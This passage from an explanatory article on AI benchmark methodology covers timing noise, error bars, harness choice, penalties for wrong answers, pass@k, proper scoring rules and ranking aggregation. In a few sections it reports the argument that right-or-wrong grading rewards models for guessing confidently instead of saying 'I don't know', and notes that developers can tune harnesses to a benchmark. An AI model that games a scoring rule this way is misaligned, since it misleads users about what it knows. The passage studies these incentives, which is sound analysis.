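| Patch met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median standard deviation across runs (points) | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

SWE-Perf's timings were the least noisy of the three, but it did worst, with only 11 of 140 tasks remaining valid, because its typical patch made almost no difference to the running time. A shift of 1.4 points in the timing is enough to make such a patch look slower than the original program, whereas a typical GSO patch still cuts the running time by about half after a shift of 4 points.

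GSO's figure is low for a different reason. Most of its patches were faster on every machine, but many failed at least once to reach the 1.2-times speed-up that GSO generally requires on every selected test.

Chen and colleagues suggest that SWE-Perf's problem comes from timing the projects' ordinary tests, which were not written to run the improved code under load. The other two benchmarks use workloads designed to measure speed. Machines with less timing noise would help SWE-Perf a little, but tasks with larger speed-ups would help much more.

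### How large a gap chance can produce

Even in identical conditions, a score depends on which items the benchmark happens to include. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from all the items that its makers could have written. Suppose that a model's true accuracy on all such items is p and that the benchmark has n of them. Each result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent results add up, which gives the number of correct answers a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get the accuracy divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

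SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that scores 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

If two models have independent scores, each with a standard error of 1.8 points, the variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The difference would have to be about 5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two equally good models would differ by 3 points or more nearly a quarter of the time, so chance alone could produce a 3-point gain.

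Comparing the models item by item can narrow the uncertainty at no extra cost. If both models find the same items hard, much of the luck in the choice of items affects them equally and cancels out. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference between the two results on each item and then the standard error of those differences. If B solves b items that A fails, and A solves c items that B fails, the formula becomes:

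SE = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 items and model B solves 415. If 25 items were solved only by B and 10 only by A, the standard error is 1.2 points, and B's 3-point lead is statistically significant. If those counts are 60 and 45, the lead is the same but the standard error is 2.0 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The published percentages would be identical in both cases, which is a good reason to publish the results for each item.

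Repeated runs reduce the variance that comes from the model's randomness. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts, giving (V + W/K) / n, where n is the number of items and K is the number of runs on each item. V is the variance due to some items being harder than others, and W is the average variance between runs on the same item. In Miller's example, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two runs then cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because only adding items reduces the variance due to item difficulty.

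On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical set-ups produced scores 2.2 to 6.0 points apart over ten runs. They calculate that an agent with typical variation needs about nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. These run counts are enough for showing that one agent is better on the benchmark's 500 items, but a claim about similar tasks in general also has to allow for the choice of items.

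Setting the temperature to 0 is not a good substitute for repeated runs. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a problem in Django, then wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code in one run and "check" the source in the other. In the first run, it looked in one file and ended with a patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched more widely and solved the task. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at that setting.

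A benchmark needs many items to detect small gains. In Miller's example, it needs 969 items for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. For the two cases above, the same formula gives about 600 items when the models disagree on few items and 1,800 when they disagree on many.

The simple formula can also understate the uncertainty, because it assumes that the items are independent. Some benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against such formulas for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, again because they understate the uncertainty. For example, if a model solves 12 items out of 12, the formula gives a standard error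 of zero.

None of these calculations allows for differences in test conditions or for a developer who publishes the best of several runs. Many reports leave out error bars.

### Four coding scores in one week

In early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released new models within a week of each other, each with a score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that the test conditions differed, sometimes substantially. The companies disclosed only some of these conditions.

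The comparison tables in the announcements also combined results from several sources. Google generally used the scores that other developers had reported for their own models, and both Google and Meta took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. Marie does not object to reusing a score if the source is clear and the test was the same. But a company may test its new model with the latest harness and carefully chosen settings, then compare it with older results that its competitors obtained with less effort.

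AutomationBench, another benchmark in the announcements, shows how much the set-up could matter. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6% in Anthropic's table, while they scored 50.3% and 46.7% in Meta's. Opus 5 was ahead in both tables, but a reader who compared its score in Anthropic's table with GPT-5.6 Sol's in Meta's would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was about 20 points better.

The top three DeepSWE scores are within 2 points of each other, so they provide almost no evidence about which model is best. Fable 5.1 trails them by 6 to 8 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, but a difference in harness could explain the gap. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points.

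### A common harness or the best one

The obvious remedy is to test every model in the same harness. If the details are public, outsiders can also repeat the test. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified describes its prompt, tools and token limits, and lists 16 items it leaves out because they don't run reliably on its computers. The standard harness includes editing tools in the styles of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which should reduce the advantage to either company's models. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded the harness, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It retested key models and now leaves the older results out of its main chart.

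A common harness may suit some models better than others. Devstral-2 is far ahead of DeepSWE-preview when both use nano-agent, but level with it when both use R2E-Gym. The choice of harness can also reorder a whole leaderboard. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the set-up of the cybersecurity benchmarks, nine of the 10 models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark, while the tenth, GPT-5.4, never moved more than one. They present their harness as a way to expose such effects, not as the one correct way to run the tests.

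The alternative is to test each model in the harness that its developer considers best. This is closer to what customers will use, and it avoids penalising a model for unfamiliar conventions. It also suits tests for dangerous abilities, which a poor harness might hide. Epoch AI accepts that measuring the most advanced capabilities requires using leading products such as Claude Code. But developers can tune their harnesses to the benchmark, so a higher score may reflect that tuning rather than a better model.

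When testers have the resources, it is best to report each model's score in both a common harness and its own. Epoch AI's SWE-bench page already includes some results from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex alongside those from its standard harness. If model B beats model A in both comparisons, the harness is unlikely to explain B's lead. If B wins only when each model uses its own harness, B's system is better, but the model itself may not be. Testing both models in a third harness that neither developer tuned would help settle the question.

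Whichever harness testers use, a score at a single token limit is not enough to evaluate a model that improves with more compute. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting scores against the amount of compute used and comparing models at equal amounts. Publishing the raw outputs also lets other researchers apply a different method of answer extraction without rerunning the models. Testing a different prompt or harness still requires a rerun, because the model's outputs would be different.

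## How single answers are scored

A scoring rule sets how many points a model gets for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Anyone who has the graded answers can change the rule without running the models again. Two reasonable rules can rank models in opposite orders based on the same answers.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and declines to answer the other 30. A leads on accuracy. But if each wrong answer loses k points and declining scores zero, A scores 60 − 40k and B scores 55 − 15k, so B leads when k is greater than 0.2.

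| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at k = 0 | Score at k = 0.2 | Score at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Model B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 52 | 40 |

A penalty of 0.2 is mild, because an exam with five options per question needs a penalty of 0.25 for blind guessing to gain nothing on average. A's lead therefore depends on scoring a wrong answer as almost no worse than a blank.

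The penalty also determines when a model should answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, while declining earns 0. Answering pays only if

p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, answering is worthwhile with any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, traces this rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

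A model outscores one that never answers only if the share of its attempts that are right exceeds the same threshold, k/(1 + k). A is right on 60% of its attempts and B on 79%, so A meets this condition for penalties below 1.5 and B for penalties up to about 3.7.

### Published rankings that depend on the penalty

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two real models much like A and B. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older model has higher accuracy, but a penalty of just over 0.04 points for each wrong answer puts the newer model ahead.

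Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Rank on accuracy | Rank at k = 1 | Rank at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 8 | 5 | 2 |

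Claude 3 Sonnet rises from seventh to first because it declined three-quarters of the questions. Even so, all eight models scored below zero at both penalties, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a penalty for wrong answers into the benchmark itself. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so k is 1. Partly right answers and refusals score zero. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

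Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the index with 4.8 despite an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus gave a wrong answer to about 31% of all questions, so a penalty of about a sixth of a point per wrong answer would have been enough to put it ahead of GPT-5. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

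The choice of scoring rule does not always change which model leads. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on both the penalised score (67) and accuracy (79%).

Penalties can also change the ranking of commercial products. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared three systems that search a collection of documents before answering, including one made by their own company, CustomGPT.ai. Google's Gemini system had the highest accuracy at 96.8%, compared with 94.8% for OpenAI's system. With a penalty of 4, OpenAI's system scored 0.86 and Google's scored 0.79.

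Part of that gap comes from an additional rule. The researchers penalised any answer, even a true one, to the 18 of the 1,000 questions whose answers were not in the documents, because the system could not have found it there. Without this rule, the scores calculated from their figures are about 0.87 and 0.85, so the order is the same but the gap is about two-thirds smaller. Even the larger gap narrowly missed their threshold for statistical significance.

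Long answers can mix many true and false claims, which makes errors harder to count. *AgenticFinBench* (NashNova Research, 2026) tested 18 AI systems on 230 open-ended finance requests. A grading model first marks each response against a list of criteria worth 100 points and subtracts points for listed faults. An audit then extracts the response's factual claims and checks them against the material the system retrieved and, where necessary, outside sources. The audit subtracts 3, 12 or 25 points for each false claim, depending on how much the claim damages the answer. A 25-point error also caps the score at 60, so a response that would otherwise have earned 92 points gets 60 rather than 67.

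The audit took 7.58 points off the leading system and moved it to fourth place, with no change to its responses. The audit also finds errors that the original criteria missed, so this change is not purely an effect of the scoring rule. A cruder audit that penalised every claim the system had no retrieved evidence for would have marked down many true statements, since between 43% and 91% of such claims were correct by the benchmark's count.

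### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks set the penalty at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason why models still make confident false statements, known as hallucinations. Their argument has four premises:

1. The most influential benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know".
2. Under that rule, a guess has a better expected score than declining.
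3. Developers train and select models to do well on those benchmarks.
4. Separate tests of hallucination have too little influence to offset this.

Therefore, developers have an incentive to build models that guess when they are unsure.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a model marks replies to real users' requests out of ten. Even there, a reply that does not help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing factual errors may get 5 or 6. Some benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, now penalise errors, so "I don't know" is less often scored the same as a wrong answer.

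If a model does not know someone's birthday, naming a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while declining to answer has none. The same is true of a model with a search engine whenever the search fails. OpenAI argues that better models will not remove this incentive to guess by getting everything right, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

The premise about developers is the most doubtful. Ravikumar raises the objection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all made their models better at declining to answer without waiting for the benchmarks to change. OpenAI's example supports the objection, since the company released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Ravikumar also cites contrary evidence from a study by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on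 average, at declining questions they should not answer. That average comes from only two pairs of models, and it concerns training rewards, which may differ from those of a public leaderboard.

To support the last premise, Kalai and colleagues cite Stanford University's AI Index, which reported in 2025 that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to become widely used. That fits their account, but nobody has measured how much weight developers give to each kind of test. The incentive to guess is real, but we don't know how much it contributes to hallucinations.

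"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the origin of hallucinations to a model's initial training rather than to grading. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a model trained to imitate text will make errors even if every statement in the text is true, because some facts follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. The paper argues that later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but that benchmark scores discourage this.

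### Telling the model how it will be scored

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose adding the scoring rule to each question, which gives models the information students usually have about whether wrong answers lose marks. The rule can state a penalty for errors or, equivalently, offer partial credit for declining to answer. Offering 75% credit for "I don't know" creates the same incentive as deducting 3 points for an error, because in both cases answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident.

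When GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were rerun on SimpleQA without a stated scoring rule, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, 20.6% to 16.0%. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini stopped declining to answer and led by 21.8% to 20.2%. The models gave new answers under the new prompt, so this was not a rescoring, but it helps explain o4-mini's original lead, which came from guessing more rather than knowing more.

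A second experiment tested whether a simple method of reducing errors would improve scores. Four leading models answered each question twice and declined if their two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would discourage a developer from using it. When the same answers were scored with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the method raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. The penalty favored the method whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty.

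Kalai and colleagues also report that the method helps when there is no penalty, provided the prompt states this. In that condition, however, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining, so the gain, from 71% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, is little evidence about the value of declining.

The models followed the stated rule poorly. Without the error-reducing method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, although the prompt had told them how confident they needed to be. They would have scored higher by declining every question. The researchers also accept the practical objection that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a model could do well on these tests and still guess too often in ordinary use.

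### One success, any success or every success

Evaluators also need a rule for scoring several attempts at the same task. Suppose model C has a 40% chance of solving each task on each attempt, while model D always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on one attempt | 40% | 50% |
| Solved on any of two attempts | 64% | 50% |
| Solved on any of five attempts | 92% | 50% |
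| Solved on all of five attempts | 1% | 50% |

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. For each measure, the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Two models with the same average p can therefore differ greatly on these two measures, depending on how their successes are spread across tasks.

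In practice, p is unknown, and putting the observed success rate into the first formula gives too low a figure on average. Averaging over every set of k runs, as Bjarnason and colleagues did, avoids this. For n runs with c successes, the result is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The matching estimate for pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

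Real agents fall between C and D. In the experiment, DeepSWE-preview scored 52.9% on pass@5 and 15.5% on pass^5. With the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would have scored 88% and 0.5%. Much of its average therefore came from tasks it could solve fairly reliably, and many of the others were beyond it even with repeated attempts.

Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds suits mathematical proofs, which a program can check. In software, a bad patch may pass the available tests, so the user's real success rate can be lower than pass@k. Counting a problem as solved only if every attempt succeeds is more informative about an agent that handles the same kind of customer request all day without supervision. Model C would be very well suited to proving theorems but poorly suited to handling those requests.

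### Scoring stated probabilities

A benchmark can ask a model for a probability instead of making it either answer or decline, but some scoring rules reward exaggeration. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if they can expect a worse score from any other report.

The Brier score is strictly proper. It is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

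q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals q. If the score used the plain difference instead of its square, the expected score for an event with a 70% chance would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, and the forecaster would do best by reporting 100% instead of 70%.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but the two can disagree about who did best. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.68 to the true outcome of each of ten yes-or-no events, and another gives 0.99 to nine of the true outcomes and 0.01 to the tenth. The first forecaster has the better log score, but the second has the better Brier score.

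| Probability given to the true outcomes | Average log score (higher is better) | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 for all ten | −0.386 | 0.102 |
| 0.99 for nine, 0.01 for one | −0.470 | 0.098 |

The cautious forecaster does better on the log score, and the bold one does better on the Brier score. Both rules encourage honest forecasts, but they penalize confident mistakes differently. On the log score, the bold forecaster's single mistake carries a penalty of 4.6 points, which would have been 6.9 if the forecaster had given the actual outcome a probability of 0.001. On the Brier score, the penalty for a mistake can't exceed 1.

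Such disagreements are common in practice. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) evaluated models that predict numbers from tables of data, such as physical or financial measurements. Across 101 datasets, the ranking of the models changed with the scoring rule. The paper also cites a study by Merkle and Steyvers in which the Brier and log score rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. It argues that no model trained on limited data can get every part of a forecast right, so no rule is best for every purpose and testers should announce theirs in advance.

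A model can score well on stated confidence without knowing any of the answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, reports how far models' confidence differs from their accuracy. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have no error on this measure. Its Brier score would also be perfect. Testers therefore need to report accuracy as well.

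### All-or-nothing scores and sudden jumps

Many tasks have several parts, and testers must decide whether to give credit for partial success. For one benchmark based on long documents, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports an "all-pass rate", the share of tasks on which the answer meets every criterion. Using this rate instead of the share of criteria met can reverse a ranking. Suppose each task has ten criteria. A system that misses one criterion on every task meets 90% of the criteria but has an all-pass rate of zero. Another system that meets all ten criteria on half of the tasks and six on each of the rest meets 80% of the criteria but has an all-pass rate of 50%.

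All-or-nothing scores can also make steady progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, described abilities found in larger models but not in smaller ones. On many tasks, scores stayed near zero or chance as model size increased, then rose steeply. Some readers worried that dangerous abilities might appear with as little warning.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric was often responsible. Suppose that an answer consists of ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If errors are independent, the score is p^10:

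| Accuracy per token | Share of perfect ten-token answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

An improvement from 50% to 70% per token is almost invisible in the score, while one from 80% to 95% looks like a breakthrough.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they scored each answer by the number of edits needed to correct it, the sharp rise became gradual. With more test questions, they also found that small models did better than chance, which a small test had been too coarse to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that credits only the top-ranked option. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a suitably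 strict metric.

Wei replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer like 37 is not much use. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't refute the main criticism, because a sudden rise in useful answers can still come from a gradual change in the model.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later challenged the criticism more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They plotted scores against pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text) instead of model size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved. They found the same pattern with continuous metrics, including the Brier score, so exact-match grading cannot fully explain it.

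In 2024, Schaeffer and another group of colleagues examined why benchmark scores remain hard to predict. In a multiple-choice test, the result depends on the probabilities the model gives to the particular wrong options as well as to the right one. A model can become steadily more likely to produce the right answer and still choose a wrong option whose probability has risen faster. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, which is harder than predicting the probability of the right answer alone.

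A steep rise in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a sudden change in capability, though sudden changes may still occur. Testers can check whether a change was sudden by also reporting a score with partial credit. That score can also show progress that is not visible in the all-or-nothing score. For example, a developer who saw only exact matches might abandon a method that had raised accuracy per token from 50% to 70%.

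### Choosing a rule from the cost of errors

The best way to choose a scoring rule is to consider the effect each answer has in use. Suppose that a right answer saves a support team 5 minutes, a wrong one takes 15 minutes to fix, and a declined question makes no difference. A wrong answer then loses three times as much time as a right one saves, so k is 3 and the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. Over 100 questions, model A loses the team five hours despite leading on accuracy, while model B saves it 50 minutes.

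Declining may have a cost too. Ravikumar gives the general threshold, where R, W and D are the values of a right answer, a wrong answer and a declined question:

p > (D − W) / (R − W)

If someone in the support team needs a minute to read each refusal, the values are 5, −15 and −1, and the threshold falls from 75% to 70%. Reading B's refusals now takes half an hour, but B still saves 20 minutes overall.

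People who use a public leaderboard differ widely in how much a wrong answer matters to them, so no single penalty suits them all. Ravikumar recommends ranking the models over a range of penalties, which takes no further testing because the answers stay the same. At a minimum, testers should publish the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers so that readers can calculate a score with the penalty that suits them. These calculations assume that the answer key is correct. If it isn't, a model may lose points for declining a question that has no right answer.

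A fixed penalty is also too simple where some errors matter much more than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing the meaning of an acronym with misstating the capacity of a lift. AgenticFinBench grades errors by severity, so its scores depend on the grader's judgement of what is severe. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. This stricter rule suits a document that a lawyer might file without rereading, but it is harsh on a first draft that a lawyer will check line by line.

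## How results are combined into a ranking

Most benchmarks contain several tasks or subjects, and few models lead on all of them. The third premise concerns the aggregation rule, which determines how much each of a model's strengths and weaknesses counts in the ranking. Changing this rule, like changing a scoring rule, requires no new test runs.

### Six common rules

Suppose model A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three tasks, while model B scores 60, 55 and 55. The table shows how they compare under six common rules.

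| Rule | How it works | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by the number of tasks | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| Harmonic mean | Divide the number of tasks by the sum of 1/score | 58.7 | 56.6 |
| Median | Take the middle score | 50 | 55 |
| Mean win rate | Find the share of other models beaten on each task, then average over tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Borda count | On each task, give a model one point for every model it beats, then add up | 1 | 2 |
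| Pairwise majority | Compare two models at a time and put the one that wins more tasks ahead | 1 task | 2 tasks |

A leads on both means and B leads on the other four rules. A is 30 points ahead on the first task and 5 points behind on each of the other two. The arithmetic mean depends on the size of each gap, so A's one large win outweighs its two small losses. The last three rules depend only on who won each task, so B's two narrow wins count for more than A's large one. A's median would be the same if its best score were 51 instead of 90.

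Someone who will use the model equally on all three tasks, and for whom a point is worth the same on each, should choose A. If w is the first task's share of the total weight, A stays ahead as long as 30w > 5(1 − w), or w > 1/7. The case for B is that points on different tasks often aren't comparable. A 30-point gain on one task may be easier than a 5-point gain on another, and some benchmarks combine percentages with measurements in other units, such as seconds.

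The harmonic mean gives the most weight to the lowest scores. If A's score on the third task fell from 50 to 5, its arithmetic mean would fall from 63 to 48, but its harmonic mean would fall from 59 to 13.

Mean win rate and Borda count produce the same order if there are no ties. A model that comes r-th out of M on a task beats M − r others, so it gets M − r Borda points and a win rate of (M − r)/(M − 1). Dividing every model's points by the same number doesn't change their order. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, shows that average rank also gives this order, even with ties, if a tie counts as half a win.

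Testers also have to decide what counts as one task. If they split the first task in two, and each model scored the same on both halves as it did on the whole, A and B would each win two tasks and B's lead on win rate would disappear. Similarly, Django's weight in SWE-bench depends on whether testers count items or projects.

### How a weak model can reverse the top two

Under Borda count, which gives a model one point for each model ranked below it on each task, the order of two models can depend on a third. Suppose three tasks rank the models A, B, C and two tasks rank them B, C, A. B finishes ahead of A, with 7 points to 6. If C is removed, A finishes ahead of B, with 3 points to 2.

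| Model | Points from the first three tasks | Points from the other two | Total | Total without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | – |

Without C, A ranks first because it beats B on three of the five tasks. With C on the leaderboard, B ranks first by 7 points to 6, although neither A nor B has changed. B gains more points from C's presence because it beats C on all five tasks, while A beats C on only three.

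Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same effect in HELM's results for MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. They ranked models by accuracy, running time and answer length, then averaged the three ranks. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus came third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 came fifth. Adding Llama 2, the least accurate model, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus down to fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus lost a place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

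### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that turns the tasks' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

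1. It produces a consistent ranking whatever the tasks' rankings are.
2. If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
3. No single task always determines the result.
4. The order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two models.

Borda count fails the fourth condition in the example above because adding C changes the overall order of A and B, even though A still ranks above B on three tasks and below B on two.

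Pairwise majority meets the fourth condition, because it compares A and B without using C's results. In the example, it ranks the models A, B, C. But it fails the first condition, because other results can produce a cycle. If one task ranks the models A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tasks to one. No ranking can agree with all three comparisons. A rule that copied the ranking from one chosen task would avoid both problems, but it would fail the third condition, and the other tasks would have no effect on the ranking.

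Such cycles occur in real results. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and answer length. Gordienko and colleagues searched through combinations of models and metrics and found a cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

Most combinations did not produce a cycle, however. In tests on 83 sets of models, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking every time when all three metrics were versions of accuracy, and 81% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Cycles can't occur if the number of metrics is odd and the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Ordering models by size might meet this condition, with the smallest models ranking highest on speed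 and larger ones ranking highest on accuracy.

Arrow's theorem applies to what Zhang and Hardt call ordinal benchmarks, which combine only rankings. Cardinal benchmarks combine the scores themselves, usually by averaging them. Adding a third model doesn't change the arithmetic means of the first two, so it can't change their order. But a cardinal benchmark depends on scores being comparable across tasks, and a task on which scores vary widely can dominate the average.

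### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily irrelevant changes could change the rankings of 18 benchmarks. For the 11 ordinal benchmarks, they took the top 20% of models and searched the rest for the group whose addition would most change the order of the top models. For the seven cardinal benchmarks, they imagined replacing some of the correct answers on each task with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order.

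Random answers affect the ranking in the same way as lowering the task's weight. If half of a task's answers are random, every gap between models on that task halves, just as it would if the task had half the weight in the average. The test on cardinal benchmarks is therefore a search for the weights that change the ranking most.

They compared this sensitivity with diversity, which measures how much the model rankings differ between a benchmark's tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. When they measured sensitivity as the share of model pairs that changed order, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst case reversed 12% of pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined tasks as different as mathematics and common sense,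 had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst case reversed 54% of pairs and moved one of the 100 models about 85 places.

A benchmark can't fully avoid a trade-off between covering different abilities and producing a ranking that doesn't depend on how its tasks are weighted. If every task ranks the models in the same order, changing the weights can't change the overall order, but the extra tasks add little information about which model is better. When the tasks measure different abilities, the benchmark covers more, but its ranking depends more on how much each ability counts.

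These figures are worst cases from a search that allowed extreme changes, such as randomizing up to 99% of a task's answers. When the search had to leave at least half of each task's answers intact, so that no task could count more than twice as much as another, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% to 13%. Seven of the 11 ordinal benchmarks had only 26 models, so their top 20% was about five models.

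### Two benchmarks for faster code

A comparison of two coding benchmarks shows how much influence a rule can give to a few tasks. Besides timing reference patches on different machines, Chen and colleagues studied the public rankings on GSO and SWE-fficiency, which both judge an agent's patch against the reference patch. GSO uses a pass rate:

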